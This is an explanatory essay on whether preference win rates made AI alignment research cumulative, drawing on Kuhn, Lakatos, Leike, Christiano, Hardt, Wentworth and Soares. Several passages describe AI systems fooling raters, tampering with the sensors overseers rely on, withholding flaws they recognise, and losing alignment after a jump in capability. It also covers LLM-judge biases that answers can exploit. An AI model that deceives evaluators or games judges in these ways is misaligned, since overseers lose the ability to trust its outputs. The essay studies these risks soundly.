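# Preference win rates in AI alignment research: cumulative science or pursuit of a proxy?

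## What a win rate is, and what it means for a field to be cumulative

A preference win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which raters prefer one AI model's answer to a specified opponent's. From 2022 to 2024, much of the research on aligning language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measured success by win rate. Some researchers think this shared measure gave the field comparable results, quick experiments and an agreed idea of progress. Others think it led researchers to focus on whatever raters happen to reward.

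Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. In the broad sense, alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers and users intend, even when nobody can easily check the result. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes one of the best-known preference metrics, uses the word more narrowly, in the phrase "alignment with human preferences". A win rate measures alignment in this narrow sense almost by definition. For alignment in the broad sense, a win rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and researchers have to show that the two move together.

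The narrow use did address a real problem. By 2023 users strongly preferred chat models trained on human feedback to the raw models they were built on, yet the two scored almost the same on the standard exams of the time, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, illustrate this with an exam question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. They gave it to the raw model LLaMA-13B and to Vicuna-13B, a version they had trained further on conversations, and then asked how the purchase affects daily life. LLaMA kept repeating a phrase about the money supply. Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs, which is clearly more useful, but a multiple-choice score does not measure that difference.

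### From comparisons to ratings

In a paired comparison, a rater sees one prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because their raters were a large and changing public, and they could not teach them all a common marking scheme. Someone who can't tell whether an answer deserves seven or eight out of ten can often still say which of two answers is better.

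A win rate depends on how researchers count draws. Suppose model A wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 35 and draws 20. Its win rate is 45% if draws count as nothing, 55% if each draw counts as half a win, and 56% if researchers discard the draws. The choice of baseline, the fixed opponent against which researchers measure a win rate, matters much more. A 70% win rate over a weak baseline may be a smaller achievement than 50% over a strong one.

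With many models in play, a table of separate win rates soon becomes unwieldy: fifty models make 1,225 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, boils the table down to one number per model. On the scale of the Elo ratings familiar from chess, it reads

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a lead translates into wins as follows.

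| Rating lead | Expected share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula, so adding a thousand points to every model would change nothing. A rating of 1,300 therefore indicates only how a model should fare against the others in the pool, not how good it is. The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This is convenient, but it rests on an assumption that may fail. Raters could prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, and no set of ratings can reproduce that pattern. Chiang and colleagues use error bars that remain valid when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, but these describe the uncertainty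 in the best-fitting ratings, which would still be a poor summary of circular preferences.

A model's overall share of wins depends on its opponents, so it isn't enough to rank models. Chiang and colleagues steer votes toward pairs of similar strength, where the ranking is least certain, so a very strong model often faces near-equals and wins only about half its battles. Their fit corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance that the platform would show that pair. They place one model below another only if the other's whole confidence interval lies above its own, so several models may share a rank.

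Developers also use comparisons to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 and many chat models since, typically begins with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. Raters compare pairs of its answers to the same prompts. The developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))})$, which is the Bradley-Terry rule on a different scale. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, usually minus a penalty for straying far from the model they began with. They include the penalty because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and its scores for unfamiliar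 ones are unreliable. When raters later compare the finished model with a baseline, they apply the same kind of judgement that was used to train it.

### Who does the comparing

The first judges were paid labellers. A developer hires them, writes their instructions and collects their verdicts. The group may be small. Chiang and colleagues report that 143 people account for the 338,704 conversations in a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, roughly 2,400 each, all in one language. An employer can tell such a group what to look for and question its members when their verdicts look odd. But every new model needs another round of paid work, and Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the result, because a single company usually employs the labellers and owns their instructions.

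In spring 2023 LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities, opened the comparison to the public through a free website called Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before voting. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a draw, or mark both answers as bad. The site chooses the pair of models and reveals their names only after the vote. A rating based on differences between models cannot record that both answers were bad, so a draw between two bad answers counts the same as a draw between two excellent ones.

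Arena's voters work in exchange for free access to the models, so the expense is running the models rather than paying raters. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of about 8,000 votes per model, and was gaining one to two thousand votes a day. At that rate a new model would have needed four to eight days to reach the average if it had appeared in every battle, and in practice it took longer because it appeared in only some of them. Voting later sped up. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts over three million votes, or roughly 6,000 a day since January 2024. Against an equally good opponent, 8,000 votes are enough to estimate a model's win rate to within about one percentage point either way, or eight rating points.

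By January 2024, the average Arena voter had cast fewer than three votes, so the site collects a few votes from each of many people. These people may not be representative of chatbot users. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) seems too generous in describing the crowdsourced prompts as "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications". The voters chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, 77% of the conversations were in English, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask chatbots at work.

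Model judges removed the need for human ones. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare the answers. Comparing two systems on the whole set, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, takes 160 calls to the judge, which can be done in minutes for a modest sum. Two later benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a fixed list of prompts, and a model judge compares each new model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena's users. With a fixed baseline, fifty models need fifty match-ups instead of the 1,225 it would take to compare every pair. But a short list of questions makes win rates less precise. If the 80 questions of MT-Bench count as independent trials, a win rate near one half is uncertain by about eleven percentage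 points either way, or some 75 rating points.

The argument for trusting GPT-4 as a judge is that it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. Over some 3,000 votes by experts and 3,000 by the public, it agreed with the human more than 80% of the time. By that measure, GPT-4 is as good a rater as another person. But two raters can disagree with people equally often and still make different kinds of error. If people differ at random, their differences average out over many votes, whereas a judge with a fixed bias makes the same mistake on every prompt, and a developer can train a model to suit that bias.

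Zheng and colleagues found several such biases. When they swapped the order of two nearly identical answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in under 24%. (The test is harsh, since even people would struggle to tell some of the pairs apart.) They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. On simple mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve, but in only 3 of 20 once the prompt included a reference solution. One inexpensive remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but quadrupled the price of a judgement.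 These figures are for the judges of 2023, and better models have since replaced them.

### Normal science and research programmes

The ideas of a "cumulative" field and of a field with agreed standards draw on the philosophy of science, above all on Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) uses "normal science" for research "firmly based upon one or more past scientific achievements" that a community accepts, for the time being, as its foundation. In a postscript to the second edition, he called such achievements exemplars. These are concrete solved problems, like the inclined plane or the conical pendulum in physics, on which people model their later work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and is the standard by which the community judges a proposed solution.

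A puzzle, in Kuhn's strict sense, has an assured solution and rules about what counts as one, but its answer need not be important. Kuhn remarks that a cure for cancer or a lasting peace is often not a puzzle, since it may not have a solution. Raising a win rate from 60% to 65% against a named baseline is a puzzle, because somebody can very probably do it and everyone will know when it has happened. Making sure that a system stays honest where its overseers cannot check it may not be a puzzle yet.

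Kuhn thought this narrowing was essential, because a community that concentrates on a small range of problems studies them at a depth it would never otherwise reach. He also warned that a paradigm can "insulate the community" from socially important problems that do not fit the form of a puzzle. Both admirers and critics of win rates could therefore quote him accurately.

Kuhn did not say that a shared standard is a correct one. When communities choose between paradigms, he wrote, "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community." In his example, painters in antiquity and again in early modern Europe agreed for centuries that their goal was to represent nature faithfully. Historians recorded a steady series of inventions, from foreshortening to chiaroscuro, that brought painters nearer to that goal, and painting was a cumulative discipline. Then painters gave up the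 goal, and those inventions no longer defined progress in painting. The earlier agreement had let people recognize progress toward faithful representation, but it had not shown that this was the right goal.

Kuhn makes a similar point about instruments. Someone who builds a device to measure wavelengths of light must show from optical theory that the numbers it assigns to spectral lines are the ones that enter the theory as wavelengths. Otherwise, in Kuhn's phrase, colleagues may conclude that the builder has "measured nothing at all". A win rate measures what particular raters preferred on particular prompts. To show that it also measures alignment in the broad sense, researchers need an argument of the kind Kuhn describes, not just more votes.

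Public leaderboards also fit awkwardly with Kuhn's account of science, because he held that only a science's own practitioners may judge its achievements and that appeals to "the populace at large" are forbidden. On Arena, public votes determine the ranking. A defender can reply that the voters are part of the measuring instrument, and that researchers still decide how much weight to give the results. This reply works as long as researchers do make that decision and do not treat the rank itself as the achievement.

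Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has yet to find a shared paradigm. Kuhn says that paradigms win by being more successful than their rivals "in solving a few problems that the group" already regards as acute. This gives little support to those who think a preparadigmatic field's members should put much of their effort into explaining their outlooks to one another until a common view emerges. Before the middle of the eighteenth century, there were nearly as many views of electricity as there were leading experimenters. Benjamin Franklin's most effective argument for his theory was his success in explaining the Leyden jar, a strange new device for storing charge, even though the theory still could not account for every known case of electrical repulsion. In alignment, the equivalent would be a result that researchers of quite different persuasions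 accept as solving a problem they already cared about. A rising win rate meets that test only if people who doubted the metric also accept that the work behind it solved such a problem.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of the same period, offers a way to judge such a tradition over time. He appraised whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos did not object to such adjustments. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's mechanics for decades although Mercury's orbit did not fit it. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that neither its predecessor nor its rivals would lead anyone to expect, and if some of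 those predictions come true, as when Halley's comet returned on schedule. It is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing, so that its members can only explain away each surprise after the event. This verdict is never final, because a degenerating programme may recover.

Research built on preference metrics has a plausible hard core, the claim that training a model toward what raters prefer makes it better aligned. An early problem was that raters, both human and machine, tend to reward length and polish, so researchers corrected the scores for answer length and style. Lakatos would judge this correction by whether the corrected score predicts anything the old one did not, such as how a model behaves in tests that were not used to design the correction.

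### Three senses of "cumulative"

Kuhn calls normal research cumulative, and both defenders and critics of win rates use the word freely. The word can refer to at least three different claims.

A field can be cumulative in three senses. First, its results can be compared, so separate groups can put their models on a single scale and learn which did better. Second, later work builds on earlier work by reusing its data, methods and trained models. Third, knowledge of the intended subject grows, which in alignment research means that researchers better understand what makes a system do as people intend.

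A field can have some of these without the others. Marathon times are comparable to the second, but a runner may learn nothing from another runner's time. Cathedral builders adopted each other's techniques for generations without a common score. A field could also have both comparable results and borrowed methods while learning about something other than its subject, such as what pleases a website visitor in the first half-minute. Kuhn is of limited help with this last possibility. He measured scientific progress by the puzzles a community solves, and in his 1970 postscript he denied that theories get nearer to the truth in any meaningful sense. On his view, a history of science could not show whether alignment research learned about alignment.

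Each claim also needs its own evidence. To establish comparability, one checks whether raters, prompts and baselines stayed the same from one paper to the next. To show that later projects built on earlier ones, one traces what they reused. Growth of knowledge is the hardest to establish because it requires a measure of alignment that does not reduce to raters' preferences. It is also the claim most exposed to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

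## The case that win rates made alignment research cumulative

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote the best-known defence of preference metrics, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), and conceded Goodhart's law at the outset. Much alignment research was conceptual, such as essays and theoretical proposals about how future systems might go wrong. Leike thought the best available sign of progress in this work was that other researchers believed there had been some, but he considered it a poor sign because they largely disagreed about whether any given piece was real progress. In July 2023 he told Daniel Filan, in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the lack of consensus was good evidence that the problem was hard, and that the field was still immature and had gathered little empirical evidence.

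### Leike's argument from iteration

Leike's remedy requires a system that at least barely works and "a proxy metric that tells you whether or not changes you're making are improvements". Researchers can then make a small change to the system, check the metric, keep the change if it helped, and repeat. He compares this to training a neural network, where a measure of error shows which way to adjust the network at each step.

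OpenAI trained InstructGPT toward the answers people preferred on prompts from its customers, and ChatGPT toward the answers they preferred in conversation. The team could then change the training settings, the mix of data or the training method, and ask raters which version did better. Two researchers who disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything to imitating good answers can test this by training both versions and comparing them, instead of relying on argument.

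Real users also noticed a fault that OpenAI had not found by running InstructGPT on public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, 2022) reports that some customers found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the raw models.

Leike admits that the metric captures unsafe answers poorly, and he expects models to learn at some point to fool the people who evaluate them. Optimising any metric indefinitely leads to over-optimisation, where the quantity the metric stands for stops improving or gets worse. But he thinks researchers can optimise some metrics "for a while before we need a better metric".

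This works only if somebody notices when the metric needs to change. The win rate alone can't show that, because it may keep rising as models learn to fool raters. Leike proposed other measures. In one, researchers plant a flaw in a model's answer and see whether raters find it, with and without help from an AI assistant. In another, they compare how often a model can tell a flawed answer from a sound one with how often it mentions the flaw when asked for criticism. A large gap would mean that the model recognises faults it does not report. His team found a surprisingly small gap, although it did not shrink in larger models. He is therefore arguing for a set of metrics that includes the win rate.

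He also requires fairly little of these metrics. He says they "definitely won't be able to track progress all the way" to a final solution, but they only have to help researchers build a system that can do useful alignment research, which people would then check. This plan relies on research being easier to check than to produce. As evidence, Leike cites an experiment at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in which committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. By his estimate, the reviewers spent about twelve hours on a paper that took its authors more than a thousand. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks. He also grants that work designed to mislead its reviewers may be a lot harder to check.

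By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and favoured a different metric, automated auditing, which he describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One AI system places the model under test in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke misconduct. Another model then rates the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far, and reports large improvements on it during 2025. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models have become more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

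Leike replaced the metric, as he had said researchers would need to. This is evidence for iterating with a proxy, but weaker evidence for win rates, because automated auditing checks for misconduct, not which answer a rater prefers. He also warns that once people can no longer follow what models do, the work will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Of the three senses of "cumulative", Leike's argument best supports the one in which results can be compared, at least within one laboratory that keeps its raters and prompts the same. It also gives some support to the idea that later work builds on earlier work, because each version can start from the last one that did well. Leike claims less about knowledge of alignment. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether the metrics point in the right direction, and says only that they can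 verify progress on shorter-term goals.

### Basic solutions before harder problems

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, published a different defence in January 2023. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for much more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in these deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF partly to get people working on its flaws.

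Christiano's main claim is that researchers can't work productively on hard alignment problems until they have built the basic solutions. Most fields solve real problems one at a time, and it is hard to persuade anyone to work on a speculative failure of RLHF when nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure. Building it also shows which worries deserve attention. Christiano thinks that much earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from human feedback required an impossible number of judgements. InstructGPT needed about 50,000 comparisons, which Leike considered quite manageable.

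More ambitious proposals also reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help evaluate another system, and then use that system to help evaluate a more capable one. Leike gave Filan the example of a model that points out bugs in a program, so that a person who would have missed them can give the program a lower rating. Both methods, like RLHF, train a model on judgments that are expensive to collect, so a team that has made RLHF work has already solved many of the engineering problems.

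One objection is that RLHF hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad while leaving bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF. He adds that they can also use it to study this failure, by training a model to satisfy a weak overseer and then having a stronger overseer check its answers.

Even so, he objects to vaguely associating "RLHF progress" with "alignment progress". He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as wrong answers in subjects where overseers can't easily judge. In a passage quoted in *AI risk intro 2*, he adds that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. He thinks researchers will have to rely more on careful reasoning than on empirical feedback for some of the highest-level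 questions. This limits how much OpenAI could learn from its customers' preferences, since customers may be content with a product even if the hardest problems remain unsolved.

Christiano's argument is mainly about later work building on earlier work. It also describes a way researchers could learn about alignment, provided that they go on to study how RLHF fails. The argument supports win rates only indirectly, because a field could reuse reward models and training code without ranking everyone's results by rater preference. Researchers do need some test of whether the basic solution works, though, and a win rate is an obvious one.

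### What happened in the rest of machine learning

This way of working began outside alignment research, and the statistician David Donoho thinks it accounts for much of the recent speed of AI research. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he credits shared data, shared code that anyone can run immediately, and challenges in which competitors pursue the same score on a public leaderboard. He suggests that these practices could have produced many striking improvements even if deep learning had never taken off.

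Organising a field around a shared task, shared data and an agreed score is usually called the common task method. It took shape in the 1980s, often with money from DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to *Pre-read*, a course handout on benchmarks, DARPA was responding to a crisis of credibility in language technology. Leike's complaint about conceptual alignment work suggests a similar problem.

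Donoho thinks the score matters because it reduces a research contribution to a number that others can reproduce. A researcher who sees a better number can run the winning code within minutes, change something and see whether the number rises again. This works only when there are shared data, shared code and a challenge. Without a challenge, researchers have no defined task. Without shared code, as in the million-dollar Netflix Prize of 2009, competitors learn who won but can't build on the winner's method. If the data are private, as in much clinical research, outsiders can't rerun the study.

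Some research on preference training fits Donoho's description well. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), for example, used a public base model, two public preference datasets and a public library of training code. The leaderboards for commercial chatbots are closer to the Netflix Prize. When a company enters a model on Arena without releasing its data or code, everyone can see the model's rank, but outsiders can't tell what produced it. Donoho warns that the winner of such a contest may have found only random tweaks that came out ahead by chance. "Competitions don't, inevitably, produce lasting results or knowledge", he writes, and he relies on critical review by other researchers to identify which advances are real.

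Donoho's evidence also comes from tasks where the score is closer to the goal. He cites CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures that has run for three decades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts the 2024 Nobel Prize awarded to John Jumper, who worked on this problem, as the first for benchmark-driven research. CASP's organisers compare each prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory, whereas a win rate depends only on what raters think of the answers. Donoho's argument therefore supports the claim that a shared score makes results comparable and, where teams share their data and code, lets them reuse each other's work. It shows that a field organised this way will get better at its score, so what the field learns depends on what the score measures.

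In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He thinks they have driven most progress in machine learning, though he agrees with the usual complaints about them, including Goodhart's law.

If researchers choose a model without looking at the test set, its score there will probably be close to its score on fresh data. The image benchmark CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so a standard bound puts the error in one model's measured accuracy at no more than about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 15,000 models at once, the bound on the largest error is only 2.6 points, provided that researchers fixed all the models in advance. But more than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, and researchers kept whatever scored well and built the next model on it. The bound no longer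 holds once the choice of models depends on the test set.

The rankings nevertheless held up. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 mostly did better on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, and the ranking on ImageNet carried over to many other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking.

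Defenders of win rates can admit that a win rate of 70% has little meaning by itself and still hold that the metric ranks training methods correctly, which is all a researcher needs to choose between two of them. Noisy votes may not be a serious problem either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the best approach to benchmarking with unreliable annotators is to collect only one label per item. Arena does something similar by collecting single votes on many prompts.

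Hardt is less confident about language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, so a weaker model may rank higher because it saw more material like the test. Models used as judges also favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for such biases with a few human labels, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels. The evidence from images also doesn't automatically apply to win rates. Researchers checked the image rankings against other sets of labelled pictures. The equivalent for win rates would be to check whether the models that raters prefer also score better on measures of honesty or safety. Without such a check, Hardt's argument supports only the claim that win rates make results comparable by ranking models.

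### Why the shared number should be a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath prove that researchers who have only comparison data have little choice of score, even if they would prefer an alternative to win rate. They describe such data using a distribution of prompts, the answers of two competitors and the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. They set two conditions for any score based on these data.

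The first, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, with one prompt, one answer from the model and one from the baseline. If a rater prefers the model's answer with probability $p$, the score must equal $h(p)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, so an answer that raters are more likely to prefer must score higher.

The second, prevalence-consistency, requires a model's overall score to be the average of its scores on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is. If 30% of prompts concern cooking and 70% concern law, the overall score must be 0.3 times the cooking score plus 0.7 times the law score. When the model or the baseline can give different answers to a prompt, the score for each answer must likewise be weighted by that answer's probability.

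Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the baseline's answer, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by how often these occur. If $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. When there are finitely many prompts and answers, any collection of them is a mixture of the simplest cases. Prevalence-consistency makes the score a weighted average over those cases, and preference-consistency determines the score in each one, so the result follows.

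The theorem rules out some measures that researchers use, including ranking accuracy, which records how often a model gives a higher probability to the preferred answer in a stored pair. A model can improve on this measure while hardly ever producing either answer, so it may be a poor guide to what users will see.

But the theorem does not specify $h$, and the ranking of models can depend on which $h$ is chosen. Suppose model A beats the baseline with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while model B beats it with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half.

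| Choice of $h$ | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability unchanged | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.41 | 0.67 | B |
| Logarithm, $\ln p$ | −0.51 | −0.65 | A |

Scoring by log-odds favours B because of its near-certain wins, while scoring by the logarithm counts against B because of its likely losses. Comparison data can't show which matters more, so the researcher has to choose the score, along with the baseline, the raters and the prompts. But if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, the same ideal model gets the highest score under every version of the score and against every baseline.

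The theorem also does not show that preferences track alignment. It takes preferences as given and identifies the evaluation that matters "based on preference data alone". If raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, preference-consistency requires a higher score for the falsehood. A researcher who deducts points for false statements will violate this condition, because two answers that raters like equally could then get different scores. She isn't making a mistake, since she has checked the facts and so has more than comparison data to go on.

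People who worry about rare disasters may also reject the averaging. If a model replaces one answer in 10,000 with something catastrophic, its ordinary win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. Such averaging may be reasonable for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but not for a system that could do serious damage with one action. The theorem supports comparable results by giving researchers who have only comparisons a reason to settle on one kind of score, but it does not bear on whether they are learning about alignment in the broad sense.

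### InstructGPT as an exemplar

None of these writers puts the case in Kuhn's terms, and in 2022 Leike called alignment research "much more pre-paradigmatic" than machine learning. But a defender could build a Kuhnian account from what they say, with InstructGPT as the exemplar. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described earlier alignment research as "rather abstract" because it focused on theory, small artificial settings or public language datasets. The paper said that OpenAI's own approach provided a clear empirical feedback loop. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that OpenAI had announced the result as significant progress on that problem. Other researchers now had a concrete success to imitate, with a recipe and a way to test variations on it.

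The recipe led to puzzles of the kind Kuhn described, such as whether developers could do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without it by training the language model directly on the comparisons. In theory DPO aims at the same ideal model as RLHF, but Zhang and Ranganath show that its training objective can improve while the win rate gets worse. The new puzzle is to find an objective that is as easy to train on as DPO's but follows the win rate more closely. Zhang and Ranganath expect many more promising ideas "as long as win rate remains the guide". They take the standard for granted and look for better ways to meet it, which is how Kuhn thought normal science proceeds.

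The standard also determines what counts as a solution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the convention that a new algorithm must beat the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. In preference training, the benchmark is usually a win rate. Researchers who disagree about what alignment requires can still agree that a new method won more comparisons.

Kuhn thought a paradigm's first successes must solve problems that the field considers acute. It is less clear that InstructGPT did this for the wider field. Christiano agrees that RLHF fixed basic problems that were widespread in raw language models, and he values this as a step toward harder work. But researchers who worried mainly that a capable system might deceive its overseers had little reason to think InstructGPT addressed their problem. The Kuhnian account therefore fits the specialty of preference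 training much better than it fits alignment research as a whole.

On this account, researchers within that specialty can compare results and reuse earlier work, since they share a test and start from the same recipe. Their knowledge also grows in Kuhn's sense, because they can now solve more puzzles about how to train models that people prefer. But OpenAI warned in its 2022 statement that if AI development went through "major discontinuities or paradigm shifts", most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

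## The case that win rates turned alignment research toward pleasing raters

Critics of win rates make three independent claims. The first is that alignment researchers chose problems on which they could show results, not the problems that make advanced AI dangerous. The second is that a field that ranks its methods by raters' votes will favor methods that please raters. The third, from the sociology of science, is that a shared score can end a field's disputes and then narrow what its members study.

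### Choosing problems that yield results

John Wentworth (2024) writes in *The Field of AI Alignment* that he used to hope alignment would move from a preparadigmatic to a paradigmatic stage, but that this hope is now "basically dead". He retells the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. He thinks researchers have formed something like a paradigm, but around easy problems rather than ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

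His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers with a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence its overseers see is misleading. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over many such cases the field fills up with people like Bob, because their progress on something is visible even though nobody can easily measure whether their work makes human survival more likely.

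Wentworth thinks something similar happens at AI companies. A chief executive wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two experts, one whose views rule out racing and one whose views might, on a generous reading, permit it. He adopts the second expert's views, and the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than the original.

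Selection can't explain why newcomers drift toward easy problems so early, so Wentworth adds a psychological account. Carol, who is also studying ELK, notices that a system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. The overseers would then see no fault to correct, so the cycle of testing and improving would break down. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as one Wentworth lists: her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. This is close to Leike's plan of building systems that do alignment research. Wentworth's list doesn't refute that plan, since people can reach a sound plan for bad reasons.

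Wentworth does not discuss win rates, but they fit his account well. A win rate gives someone in Bob's position a result within weeks, in a form funders understand. It does not help with Carol's problem, because raters who see only a doctored record will prefer the system that doctored it.

The argument has a large gap, which Wentworth acknowledges. He takes it "mostly" as given that most of the field is searching under the streetlight, and says he isn't trying to convince people who disagree. He also grants that the easy problems may be the right ones. His model predicts that researchers will gather around easy problems in either case, so their doing so can't show that they chose badly. To show that, he needs a separate argument that the easy problems don't lead to the hard ones. He refers readers to a series of his own posts and to an essay by Nate Soares.

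In a later review on the forum where the essay appeared, one reader wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Another reviewer, who liked the essay better, doubted that researchers must aim directly at one big problem, and thought that people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity. According to Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun used the streetlight image against colleagues who wanted more theory. He said that sticking to methods because they can be studied theoretically, while ignoring methods that work better, was like looking for lost keys under a street light.

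### Alignment that survives a jump in capability

In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects the kind of discontinuity that OpenAI warned about that year. He calls it the "sharp left turn".

Soares expects that at some point an AI system will begin to work well in areas far outside its training, as humans can reshape the world in ways that chimpanzees can't. Many of its new abilities will not come from training. The system might build on its own discoveries, much as people today get many of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. Training may have nudged the system toward good behaviour at every step, but nothing will do so while it gains abilities by other means. Soares compares this to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans went on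 to invent birth control. He expects the methods that keep today's systems well behaved to fail in the same way.

He then asks whether each current plan would solve this problem if it succeeded on its own terms. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful. Soares replies that its supporters would need a reason to think truthfulness is more likely than other trained properties to survive the jump. He would consider it an enormous advance if anyone could make a highly capable system reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible. Another plan is to train a second system to reveal what the first one knows. If the second system falls behind, it will no longer understand the first. If it keeps pace, it goes through the same jump, and its developers must find a way to keep it honest.

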